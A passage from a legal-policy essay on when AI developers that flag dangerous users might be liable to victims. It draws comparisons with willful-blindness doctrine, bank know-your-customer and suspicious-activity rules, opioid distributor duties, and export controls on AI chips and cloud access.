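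O'Leary said OpenAI worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that some of the change came before the February attack. Federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but they don't exclude improvements made before it. Gebala's lawyers could therefore ask why OpenAI hadn't looked again at people it had already banned. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked Altman in March to apply the changes retroactively. Solomon also said Altman had agreed to involve Canadian privacy, mental-health and law-enforcement experts in identifying and reviewing high-risk cases.

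OpenAI now refers many more users to the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had typically made about 15 to 30 referrals a year. In October 2026, OpenAI announced more than 200 in the third quarter, which is at least 26 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown and no way to check the number. The company has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026.

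OpenAI has also added responses less drastic than calling the police. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might pause an account after several such chats. If OpenAI keeps a record of each ended chat, those records could help a victim show that it had reason to know the user was dangerous.

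Anthropic follows similar steps with its chatbot, Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* reports that Anthropic's software flags threatening content, human reviewers assess serious cases, and the company may then contact the police. In September 2026, a Florida user wrote that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and investigators say she mentioned a new gun the next day. She now faces a felony charge. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property.

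Reports like these do not always lead the police to a dangerous person. Anthropic told the FBI about a South Korean man who had threatened to bomb its headquarters, and police searched his apartment on December 2. *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that they found no explosives and concluded that there was no danger. The man said he had been joking. *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* (IBTimes UK) notes that Anthropic has not publicly explained the criteria it applied.

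If a developer reports a user as a credible threat but leaves his account open, it can hardly claim later that it had no reason to worry. The developer might point out that the police found nothing, much as Hertz relied on the fact that the state had given Ege back his license. That defense would be weaker here, because police who search an apartment and find no bomb are not certifying that the user can safely use a chatbot.

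### Willful blindness

Courts treat willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its own design infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying.

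*Hard Rock Cafe v. Concession Services* (1992) separates willful blindness from carelessness. A vendor had sold counterfeit T-shirts at a flea market, and the trial judge found the market's owner willfully blind. The appeals court set that finding aside because it rested only on the owner's failure to take reasonable precautions. The court also relied on § 12 of the Restatement to hold that "reason to know" did not require the owner to look for counterfeits.

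Under the *Global-Tech* test, a developer that has never built a classifier is ignorant, and perhaps negligent, but not willfully blind to a particular user. A developer would meet both parts of the test if its safety chief heard that a user was probably planning a shooting and told staff not to open the file.

In that second case, the victim has little need to prove willful blindness, because the safety chief already had reason to know. Willful blindness matters more for claims that require actual knowledge, such as aiding and abetting. Export rules also define knowledge to include a version of it.

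### What zero data retention removes

A developer cannot review a conversation it has deleted. If a consumer refuses to let Anthropic train on their chats, it stores those chats for up to 30 days. If its systems flag a chat, it keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data*. For several years after it deletes the text, the scores may be its only evidence that the user was dangerous.

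Some business customers negotiate zero-data-retention agreements. Under these, Anthropic does not store their prompts or the model's answers, except as needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It still keeps the classifier results.

Anthropic has explained that a developer that doesn't keep the text may miss an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. It may also miss an espionage or extortion campaign, which may show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists an exception for "Covered Models", which require 30 days' retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped its retention requirement for those two advanced models in September 2026, after businesses objected. Business customers can now decide who reviews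 flagged activity.

Suppose a hospital has such an agreement and one of its employees uses the model to plan an attack. The developer might have a few high scores but no messages, which makes "reason to know" hard to prove. If the hospital reviewed the flags, it would know much more than the developer and would be the more natural defendant. The developer had no suspicion about that employee when it signed the agreement, so signing was not willful blindness. Renewing the agreement after months of serious flags from one account, without asking the hospital about them, would be closer to willful blindness.

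### The reward for not looking

If only knowledge creates liability, a developer that monitors its users can be worse off than one that does not. A developer that runs a classifier, reviews a user's account and mistakenly leaves it open faces an entrustment claim based on its own files if that user commits an attack. If the same attack came from a user of a developer that never monitored anyone, that developer could truthfully say that it knew nothing.

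Online services faced a similar problem in the 1990s. A federal judge cleared CompuServe, which did not review the content at issue before it appeared. Later, in 1995, a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a defamatory post, partly because the company screened its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, partly to stop the law from punishing companies that tried to moderate.

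Companies sometimes look for misuse even when the law does not require it. Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but not to search for it. OpenAI nevertheless made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* explains that the company looks for this material with classifiers and with hash-matching, which compares uploads with known illegal images. So the incentive to stay ignorant is not overwhelming. But recognizing a known image is much easier than deciding whether a teenager's story about a shooting describes a real plan.

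A court could remove much of the reward for not monitoring users by adopting a "should know" test. But as *Buschlen* shows, that wording does not always oblige a supplier to investigate. If a court did require investigation, developers would have little guidance on how much monitoring was enough, and a jury that had just heard about a school shooting might conclude that the warning signs had been obvious when they had not.

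Legislatures could require monitoring directly. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a narrower duty to tell the police about clear threats, with independent experts reviewing difficult cases. A reporting duty without a monitoring duty could give companies another reason not to look for threats.

Monitoring every user has drawbacks. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, objects that even a specialist agency would depend on companies constantly scanning private conversations, and would see only fragments of language without knowing the person's circumstances (CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*). Geist (2026) also warns that making chatbot companies liable over reporting private conversations creates risks. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian expert in cybersecurity law, says that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable"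 (quoted in CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*). In the United States, compulsory scanning might also make a company a government agent under the Fourth Amendment, and defendants could then try to exclude the evidence it found.

These objections are strongest when a company reports a flagged user to the police. To avoid liability for negligent entrustment, the company would only have to stop serving the user, which does less harm if the flag was wrong.

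The remaining proposal is to protect developers that act on flags from liability. Protection only for those that close a dangerous account would not help a developer that reviews an account in good faith and wrongly leaves it open, though that developer is the most exposed by its own records. But if the protection covers every review, however poor, victims lose their best claims. Courts can also read such protection broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to a company even though it had received complaints about the posts.

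A legislature could protect developers that review users carefully, but still hold them liable if their staff judged a user dangerous and they served him anyway. A victim still couldn't prove that a developer knew a user was dangerous if it had never reviewed him, so this protection would work only if developers also had some duty to monitor users.

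## What must banks find out about customers, and can victims sue them?

Banks in the United States have the kind of monitoring duty that AI developers lack. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as amended, requires them to find out who their customers are, watch their accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, writes most of the detailed rules. According to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added customer identification and made anti-money-laundering programs compulsory. Casinos, insurers and jewel dealers need such programs too.

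The government can impose large penalties on a bank or broker that breaks these rules. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, the largest penalty it has ever imposed on a securities broker, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). People who lose money to a bank's dishonest customers have had much less success recovering it from the bank.

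### Opening an account

The federal regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, published in the eCFR, requires a bank to get a company's name, physical address and taxpayer number before opening an account for it. For a personal account, it also requires the customer's date of birth. It lets a foreigner give a passport number instead of a taxpayer number. Since June 2025, banking regulators have let banks get the taxpayer number from a third party instead of the customer.

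The bank must check these details within a reasonable time after opening the account. It can inspect documents, such as a driver's license or a company's articles of incorporation, or compare what the customer said with a credit agency's records. Its procedures must enable it to "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". A bank that opens accounts for anybody who types in a plausible name does not meet this standard. But the standard does not require certainty, so a bank that accepts an excellent forgery after sensible checks may still have complied.

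The bank's written program must also cover what happens if the bank cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows who a customer is, including when it should refuse the account or close it. The bank compares customers' names with government lists of suspected terrorists, and it keeps customers' identifying details for five years after an account closes. It does not have to identify an existing customer again if it reasonably believes it knows who that customer is, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for federal bank examiners.

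### The people behind a company

Banks once had no general duty to identify the people who owned or controlled their corporate customers. Articles of incorporation prove that a company exists but may not reveal who profits from it. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) explains that criminals and corrupt officials could therefore use the financial system anonymously.

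eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* now requires a bank to identify anyone who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of a company, as well as one person with significant responsibility for running it. Suppose the man owns 60 percent of the furniture company and manages it, while his cousin owns 25 percent and a friend owns 15. The bank must identify the man and his cousin but not the friend. If five relatives owned 20 percent each, the bank would only have to identify whoever ran the company.

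The bank must verify that these people are who they claim to be. But it may rely on the company's statement of who the owners are, unless it knows facts that would reasonably make it doubt that statement. This exception works much like "reason to know" in § 390 of the Restatement.

FinCEN recently reduced the checking it requires of banks. Since February 2026, a bank must identify a company's owners only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for another check. FinCEN considered this unlikely to undermine the system, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government. FinCEN proposed in November to write the change into the regulation, as WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection*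 (2026) explains. The proposal would also let banks get ownership details from third parties if the customer certifies that the details are accurate, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

In August 2026, FinCEN also permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) warns that foreign owners may be able to avoid reporting by forming a company in the United States. Banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them, but they won't have a federal register of American companies to check the answers against.

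### From an alert to a report

The bank also has to understand what the account is for, so that it can judge the risk and recognize unusual activity. A furniture importer that expects a few payments a month from shops should look different from a restaurant that deposits cash every night. The program rule in eCFR also requires the bank to monitor the account for suspicious transactions and, depending on the risk, keep its customer information up to date.

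For six months, the furniture company receives a few payments from shops. Then $180,000 arrives in one week from 40 individuals, and the man wires nearly all of it abroad the next day. The bank's software raises an alert. An employee asks him for invoices, but he doesn't send any.

The bank now probably has to file a suspicious activity report. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* applies to transactions of at least $5,000 when the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money came from a crime. It also covers a transaction that is unusual for the customer if the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

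If the bank detects those facts on March 1 and has a suspect, it must file by March 31. Without a suspect, it has until April 30. In an urgent case, such as ongoing money laundering, it must also phone the police immediately.

"Reason to suspect" is a lower standard than "reason to know" that someone is likely to cause harm, so a bank may have to report a customer on evidence too weak for an entrustment claim. But the reporting rule doesn't require the bank to close the customer's account. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so they can trace the money.

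The bank must not tell the man that it has reported him. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the banking regulators, clarifies that the bank can still ask him where the money came from, or tell him that it is closing his account over suspected fraud. The regulation also protects the bank from liability to anyone for making the report and for keeping it secret from him. On its face, that protection does not cover a bank that reports nothing, or one that carelessly keeps serving a customer it has reported.

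Regulators now want banks to concentrate on larger risks. Under FinCEN's April 2026 proposal, an anti-money-laundering program could count as effective without preventing every minor misuse, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. Morrison Foerster notes that the Federal Reserve proposed in July to focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they don't have to document a decision against filing a report. This saves banks work but may leave less evidence of why an employee dismissed an alert.

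### When a victim sues the bank

Suppose one of the 40 people who paid the furniture company was a retired teacher who thought she was investing $50,000. The man has disappeared, so she sues the bank, though she has never been its customer.

In *AmSouth Bank v. Dale* (2004), a federal appeals court held that private parties cannot sue under the Bank Secrecy Act, and other courts have agreed. A victim would therefore have to rely on state negligence law and show that the bank owed her a duty of care.

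Eric Eisenberg failed at that step in *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002). He had wired $1 million to a Wachovia account whose holder was using the name of Bear Stearns, an investment bank. Eisenberg argued that Wachovia had been careless in letting the swindler open and use the account. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, applying Virginia law, held that Wachovia owed him no duty because he was not its customer and had no direct relationship with it.

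Courts worry that if victims didn't need a relationship with the bank to sue, a bank would owe a duty to anyone who might send money to one of its customers. That concern is reasonable because a large bank handles an enormous number of payments and sees little of the dealings behind them, but it is less persuasive when the name on the account is itself a warning sign. In *Eisenberg*, the claim still failed for lack of a relationship, so a jury never decided whether Wachovia had been careless.

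*Lerner v. Fleet Bank* (2006) is an important exception. David Schick, a New York lawyer, persuaded people to give him money for real-estate investments and promised to hold it for them in escrow. He was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The plaintiffs alleged that checks on his escrow accounts had bounced and that his banks had failed to report this to a state fund that protects lawyers' clients, as New York's rules required.

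The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit let a negligence claim against the bank proceed. It accepted that a bank usually has no duty to protect strangers from its customers' intentional wrongs, but Schick's accounts held other people's money, and the bank knew that. New York law requires a bank with clear signs that someone is misappropriating such funds to make reasonable inquiries, and treats the bank as knowing what those inquiries would have revealed.

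The exception would probably not help the teacher. The furniture company had an ordinary business account, and the bank could not tell from it that the company was holding money for her. If the man had opened a lawyer's escrow account and repeatedly overdrawn it, she would have a much better case.

She could also claim that the bank aided the fraud, but that normally requires proof that the bank actually knew about it. Coquina Investments proved this in a suit against TD Bank over a Ponzi scheme run by Scott Rothstein, a Florida lawyer. A jury awarded about $67 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in 2014. TD Bank had produced a copy of a customer due-diligence form on which the words "high risk" were not visible, and the trial judge penalized the bank for this and other failures to hand over evidence.

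The secrecy of suspicious activity reports makes these cases harder to prove. A bank must refuse to produce a report even under subpoena, and it may not reveal whether one exists. The teacher can still seek the payment records and account forms, because the secrecy rule does not cover the underlying facts. But she can't find out whether the bank reported the man, and the bank can't defend itself by showing that it did.

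### Why breaking the rules is usually not enough

Suppose the bank never checked the man's identity. The teacher might argue that this was negligence per se, meaning that breaking the rule was itself negligent. A cyclist hit by a driver who ran a red light can make the same argument. Traffic laws exist to protect people like the cyclist from collisions, so he does not have to prove separately that a careful driver would have stopped.

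The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) limits negligence per se to violations of statutes designed to protect people like the victim from the kind of accident that occurred. The Bank Secrecy Act fits poorly because Congress wanted records that would be useful to investigators, and later added the aims of preventing money laundering and protecting the financial system. In 2016, when FinCEN explained the benefits of identifying companies' owners, it listed help for law enforcement, sanctions and tax compliance, but not compensation for fraud victims.

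The teacher could answer that fraud is one of the crimes these rules now target. FinCEN and the banking regulators issued their 2026 statement partly out of concern about check and other payment fraud. This makes her argument stronger than it would have been in 1970, but it doesn't show that Congress meant to protect individual investors.

The teacher must also show that the bank owed her a duty of care. A statute used for negligence per se normally defines careful behavior for someone who already owes that duty. If the bank owes her none, its breach of the identification rule does not support her negligence claim. In the *Agape* litigation, over another Ponzi scheme, a federal judge in New York refused to base a duty to victims on the act's monitoring requirements when Congress had given them no right to sue.

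*McKenna v. Beesley*, the California license-check case, came out differently because car owners already had a duty not to entrust their cars to unfit drivers, and the statute only specified what they had to check. A screening rule therefore helps victims most when the common law already protects them. Without that protection, a regulator may be the only one who can enforce the rule.

### Why opioid distributors face more risk

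Companies that distribute prescription opioids must also monitor their customers. Federal drug regulations require a distributor to have a system for detecting suspicious orders, including those that are unusually large or frequent or depart from a pharmacy's normal pattern, and to report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration. In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the agency's view that a distributor must also refuse to ship a suspicious order unless it investigates and resolves the suspicion.

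The Controlled Substances Act, like the Bank Secrecy Act, gives victims no direct right to sue, but thousands of cities, counties and states used the distributors' monitoring duties to support claims under state tort law. The three largest distributors, AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), Cardinal Health and McKesson, agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle most of the government claims. The companies plainly thought the risk was serious, although a settlement does not establish that the claims were legally valid.

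The city of Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County took their claims to trial instead. The three distributors had shipped about 81 million opioid doses to the area over eight years. The city and county argued that this was a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, and sought more than $2.5 billion to deal with the effects of addiction. In 2022, federal judge David Faber ruled for the companies. He thought nuisance law did not cover the sale of a product, that the companies had not behaved unreasonably, and that doctors' prescribing accounted for the volume of pills.

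The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Eisenberg*, reversed Faber's ruling in *City of Huntington v. AmerisourceBergen* in October 2025. It first asked West Virginia's highest court whether the state's nuisance law could cover opioid distribution. That court declined to answer, and the Fourth Circuit then concluded that the law could. It also found legal errors in Faber's understanding of the distributors' federal duties and the cause of the harm. It sent the case back to the trial court, where the companies may still win on other grounds.

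Other courts disagree about nuisance claims. In December 2024, Ohio's supreme court held that a state product-liability statute barred such claims, in a case where two counties had won $650 million from pharmacy chains. Private victims have also struggled. In 2023, relatives of people with opioid addictions lost a jury trial against distributors they had sued under a Georgia law on drug dealing.

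A drug distributor resembles a gun shop more than a bank does, because it supplies a dangerous physical product whose misuse can kill. It also has a duty to stop suspicious shipments, which is what a tort plaintiff says it should have done, whereas a bank can meet its reporting duty and leave the account open. But Huntington did not have to show that the distributors knew which patient would become addicted. It relied on the total volume of pills, much as the plaintiffs in the gun case *Hamilton* relied on broad patterns of sales, and public nuisance suits that kind of argument better than negligent entrustment does.

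### How much crime does the screening catch?

In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies follow international rules on identifying customers. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the emails so that some seemed to come from ordinary customers and others suggested links to corruption or terrorism.

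In 48 percent of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Many firms seemed to pay little attention to obvious signs of risk.

The experiment tested firms that form companies, not banks. The American firms had no general legal duty to identify the companies' owners, so their answers are weak evidence of how American banks behave when a regulator can fine them. The researchers also did not complete the purchases, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that businesses make the checks that rules require.

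Banks can also fail badly at monitoring transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges including conspiracy to commit money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Prosecutors found that over roughly six years, the bank's automated system did not monitor 92 percent of its transactions by value, or about $18.3 trillion.

Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, about 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. If that rate applied across the group, about 16 alerts in 10,000 would have led to a follow-up.

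This probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies in 2020. About 72 percent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. FinCEN can also find patterns across many reports. It linked 33,904 of them to about $12.7 billion in suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, according to Morrison Foerster.

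Governments appear to recover only a small share of laundered money. In 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system, probably around 0.2 percent. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimated that the rules disrupt less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and cost businesses over a hundred times what governments recover.

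Nobody can measure laundered money directly, so these percentages are rough. They also leave out criminals whom the checks discouraged. But neither estimate supports the idea that identifying customers and monitoring their payments stops most misuse.

### Customers whom banks turn away

A bank can reduce its risk by refusing whole groups of customers instead of judging each one. The GAO estimated in 2018 that about 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because serving them meant more regulatory scrutiny. Many of these customers ran lawful businesses that handled a lot of cash.

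Charities have had similar trouble. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported problems with banks. Delayed transfers were common, and about 6 percent of the charities had lost an account. Some of the burden of screening therefore falls on people who have done nothing wrong, though the figures don't show how many of the decisions were mistaken, since some customers may really have been risky.

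Banks now face political pressure not to exclude customers. FinCEN notes that in 2026, federal regulators finalized rules that bar the regulators from pushing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views. According to a headline in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026), one of those regulators had identified "problematic debanking practices" at nine large banks.

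Governments can also use a screening system for purposes other than its original one. WilmerHale explains that FinCEN's November proposal would expressly let banks ask about the immigration and employment status of a company's owners, and that the proposal raises concerns about discrimination. A customer who gave information to help prevent money laundering may not expect a bank to use it for another purpose.

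### From payments to conversations

The rules on identity would be the easiest to apply to AI. A developer could collect a name and date of birth, check them against a document and keep them after closing an account. Even a modest version of the bank rule might have matched Van Rootselaar's second account to the one OpenAI had closed. It would help less with a user who had no history, because proof of identity does not show what someone plans to do.

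Ownership checks would help a developer find out who is behind a business that uses its model. But someone who owns 25 percent of a tutoring company may have nothing to do with a student who types dangerous questions into its app. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose that universities vouch for the individual researchers who use biological AI tools, which would come closer to identifying the actual user.

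AI companies would find it harder to copy banks' monitoring. The bank in the example knew what the furniture company expected to earn, saw $180,000 arrive from the wrong kind of customer, and could ask for invoices. A chatbot company has no comparable baseline for most users. Someone who has asked about recipes for months may suddenly ask how a rifle works because he is writing a novel, has inherited a gun or intends to shoot someone. If the company asks him why, it gets only his written answer, with nothing like an invoice to support it.

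Banks have to judge intent too, since identical transfers can pay for furniture or hide a fraud. They have amounts, dates and counterparties to go on, yet they still raise many false alarms. A system that reads private conversations for signs of violence would probably have at least as much trouble, and people may mind its mistakes more than a bank's questions about an invoice. Delay also matters more when the threat is violence. A bank's 30-day reporting deadline may be tolerable when police want to trace money afterward, but it would be useless against a user who plans to attack a school tomorrow.

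Victims of AI misuse might have better claims than the teacher, because many suffer physical injuries, which negligence law protects against more readily than lost money. A court could also compare a developer that keeps serving a flagged user to a distributor that ships a suspicious order. But a new rule requiring developers to screen users would not settle liability unless the legislature also decided whether victims could sue over a breach.

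The legislature would also have to decide whether to copy the banks' secrecy rule. If that rule had applied to OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could still have sought Van Rootselaar's messages, but the company would have had to refuse to say whether it had reported her.

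## What must exporters ask, and do the rules reach AI models?

An American exporter can usually sell to a stranger without checking what he says about himself, unless something about the order looks wrong. This is looser than the rule for banks, which must identify everyone who opens an account. The exporter's rule comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The regulations cover most American goods, software and technology with civilian uses. In June 2026 the department applied them to two AI models, and Anthropic cut off every user of both because it could not tell which users were foreign.

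### When a sale needs a license

An exporter first looks up the item in the regulations, which list sensitive products by number. That number and the destination together determine whether a sale needs a license. Advanced AI chips, for example, are listed under 3A090.

An item that needs no license for a particular country may still need one because of how the buyer plans to use it or who the buyer is. *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a license for any covered item if the exporter knows that it will be used in certain nuclear activities. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that it considers a threat to American interests, and exporters generally need its permission to supply them.

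Ignorance is no defense to shipping a listed item without a license. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. Knowledge matters most for the controls on use. Under those controls, an ordinary pump, for example, needs a license only if the exporter knows where it will end up.

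### A bakery orders lasers

The "Know Your Customer" guidance for exporters, in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, requires much less than the banking rules do. An exporter may rely on what the customer says if it sees no red flag and no other rule expressly requires it to check. If the information it receives contains a red flag, the exporter must inquire before going ahead.

One of BIS's examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Suppose the order comes from abroad, and the lasers need no license for that country. The manufacturer's clerk notices that lasers do not fit a bakery's business, so she has to ask what they are for. If the owner says he is starting a workshop to engrave metal signs, and sends the lease and a list of the metals, the manufacturer can reasonably accept the explanation and ship.

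Now suppose he replies only that the lasers are "for the business". He turns down installation and training and gives a freight forwarder as the final destination, both of which are also on BIS's list. The clerk takes the file to the export manager, who looks at everything together and still can't explain the order. She may refuse it, or send BIS all the information in a license application and wait. If she ships the lasers and they turn up in a nuclear weapons laboratory, BIS can argue that the manufacturer knew where they were going, even though nobody told it.

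The manufacturer can't avoid responsibility by telling its clerks never to ask bakers about lasers. BIS calls this self-blinding and warns that a policy of avoiding "bad" information would usually count against a company facing a penalty. It adds that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, so a firm needs a way for clerks to report suspicions to their manager.

### The same words, a different test

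The EAR define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning the facts. The wording dates from 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a blog on corporate enforcement.

The EAR treat "reason to know" as another term for "knowledge", whereas the tort test depends on what a reasonable person would infer. Suppose the export manager naively but sincerely believes that the baker wants lasers for cutting sponge cake. She would have reason to know of the danger in the tort sense, but not under the EAR, because she was not aware of a high probability of it. The difference matters less in practice, because officials will seldom believe that anyone was so naive.

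BIS once proposed to close most of the gap. Its draft in the Federal Register (2004) would have added a reasonable-person standard to the definition of "knowledge" and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". The definition still had its old wording in 2025.

The export test is wider than the willful-blindness test in *Global-Tech*, because it does not always require deliberate steps to avoid the truth, but narrower than a "should know" test, at least where the latter includes a supplier's duty to investigate.

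Export Law Blog points out that the definition of knowledge in the export rules doesn't settle when a company knows something through its employees. GW Thompson Law discusses an exporter that BIS accused of acting with knowledge after an outsider had sent it a tip. The charging letter did not establish whether anyone had read the tip, and the firm doubts that an unread tip should be enough to show knowledge. An AI developer with an unread warning in its support inbox could make the same argument.

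BIS's Office of Export Enforcement brings the civil cases, many of which settle, and the Justice Department prosecutes willful violations. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement based on what an exporter had reason to know as a tougher use of the definition of knowledge. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a California maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List and had bought under another name.

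The guidance covers customers who come back under new names. A new customer is a red flag if its senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, particularly if the exporter used to supply that company with similar items. Under a similar rule for AI developers, the match between Van Rootselaar's two ChatGPT accounts would have been a reason to stop and ask questions.

### Renting what a buyer may not import

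A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced American chip may still be able to use one over the internet if the chip is in a data center in Malaysia. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, called this "simply renting what they can't buy" when he introduced a bill on the subject, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The rules on shipping did not clearly prohibit it, and BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software in the cloud was not an export.

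In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out computing power identify customers who use enough of it to build a frontier model, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Small customers would be exempt. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can limit a customer's computing power or cut off access at any time, whereas a chip is hard to take back once sold.

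The scheme applies to people who train models. A teenager who asks a finished chatbot about guns uses very little computing power, so a provider that followed the scheme perfectly would not have noticed Van Rootselaar.

The Commerce Department took up part of the idea in a rule it proposed in January 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* says the rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs, much as banks do, aimed at foreign customers. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025.

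Just before that, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on the control list for the first time. JD Supra (2025) explains that it covered closed-weight models, whose developers had not published the weights. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also added a red flag for cloud companies. A provider helping certain foreign companies train such a model was to ask whether the customer meant to export it.

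Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind and not enforce it, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) recounts. At the same time, BIS published guidance on chip diversion, whose red flags included a data center that could not show it had the power and cooling to run the chips it had ordered. BIS also warned suppliers that they could need a license if they knew a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence.

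The formal rescission came only in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removed the control on model weights. The same rule created a new control on remote access to chips, which took effect on November 19.

A supplier now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

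Unlike the usual guidance, the new rule requires the supplier to ask questions before anything looks suspicious. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects the supplier to obtain records of the data center's own customer checks, including who owns those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, that is itself a red flag. In January 2026, BIS had similarly made "rigorous" customer checks against unauthorized remote access a condition of some chip licenses for China (Federal Register, 2026).

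The November rule might cover some AI services. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) interprets it as covering computing used to train or supply models for the restricted companies. A developer that served a Chinese company from a large overseas data center might therefore need to check whether a license is required. That would depend on where the customer has its headquarters, not on whether a user has made a dangerous request, such as asking how to attack a hospital.
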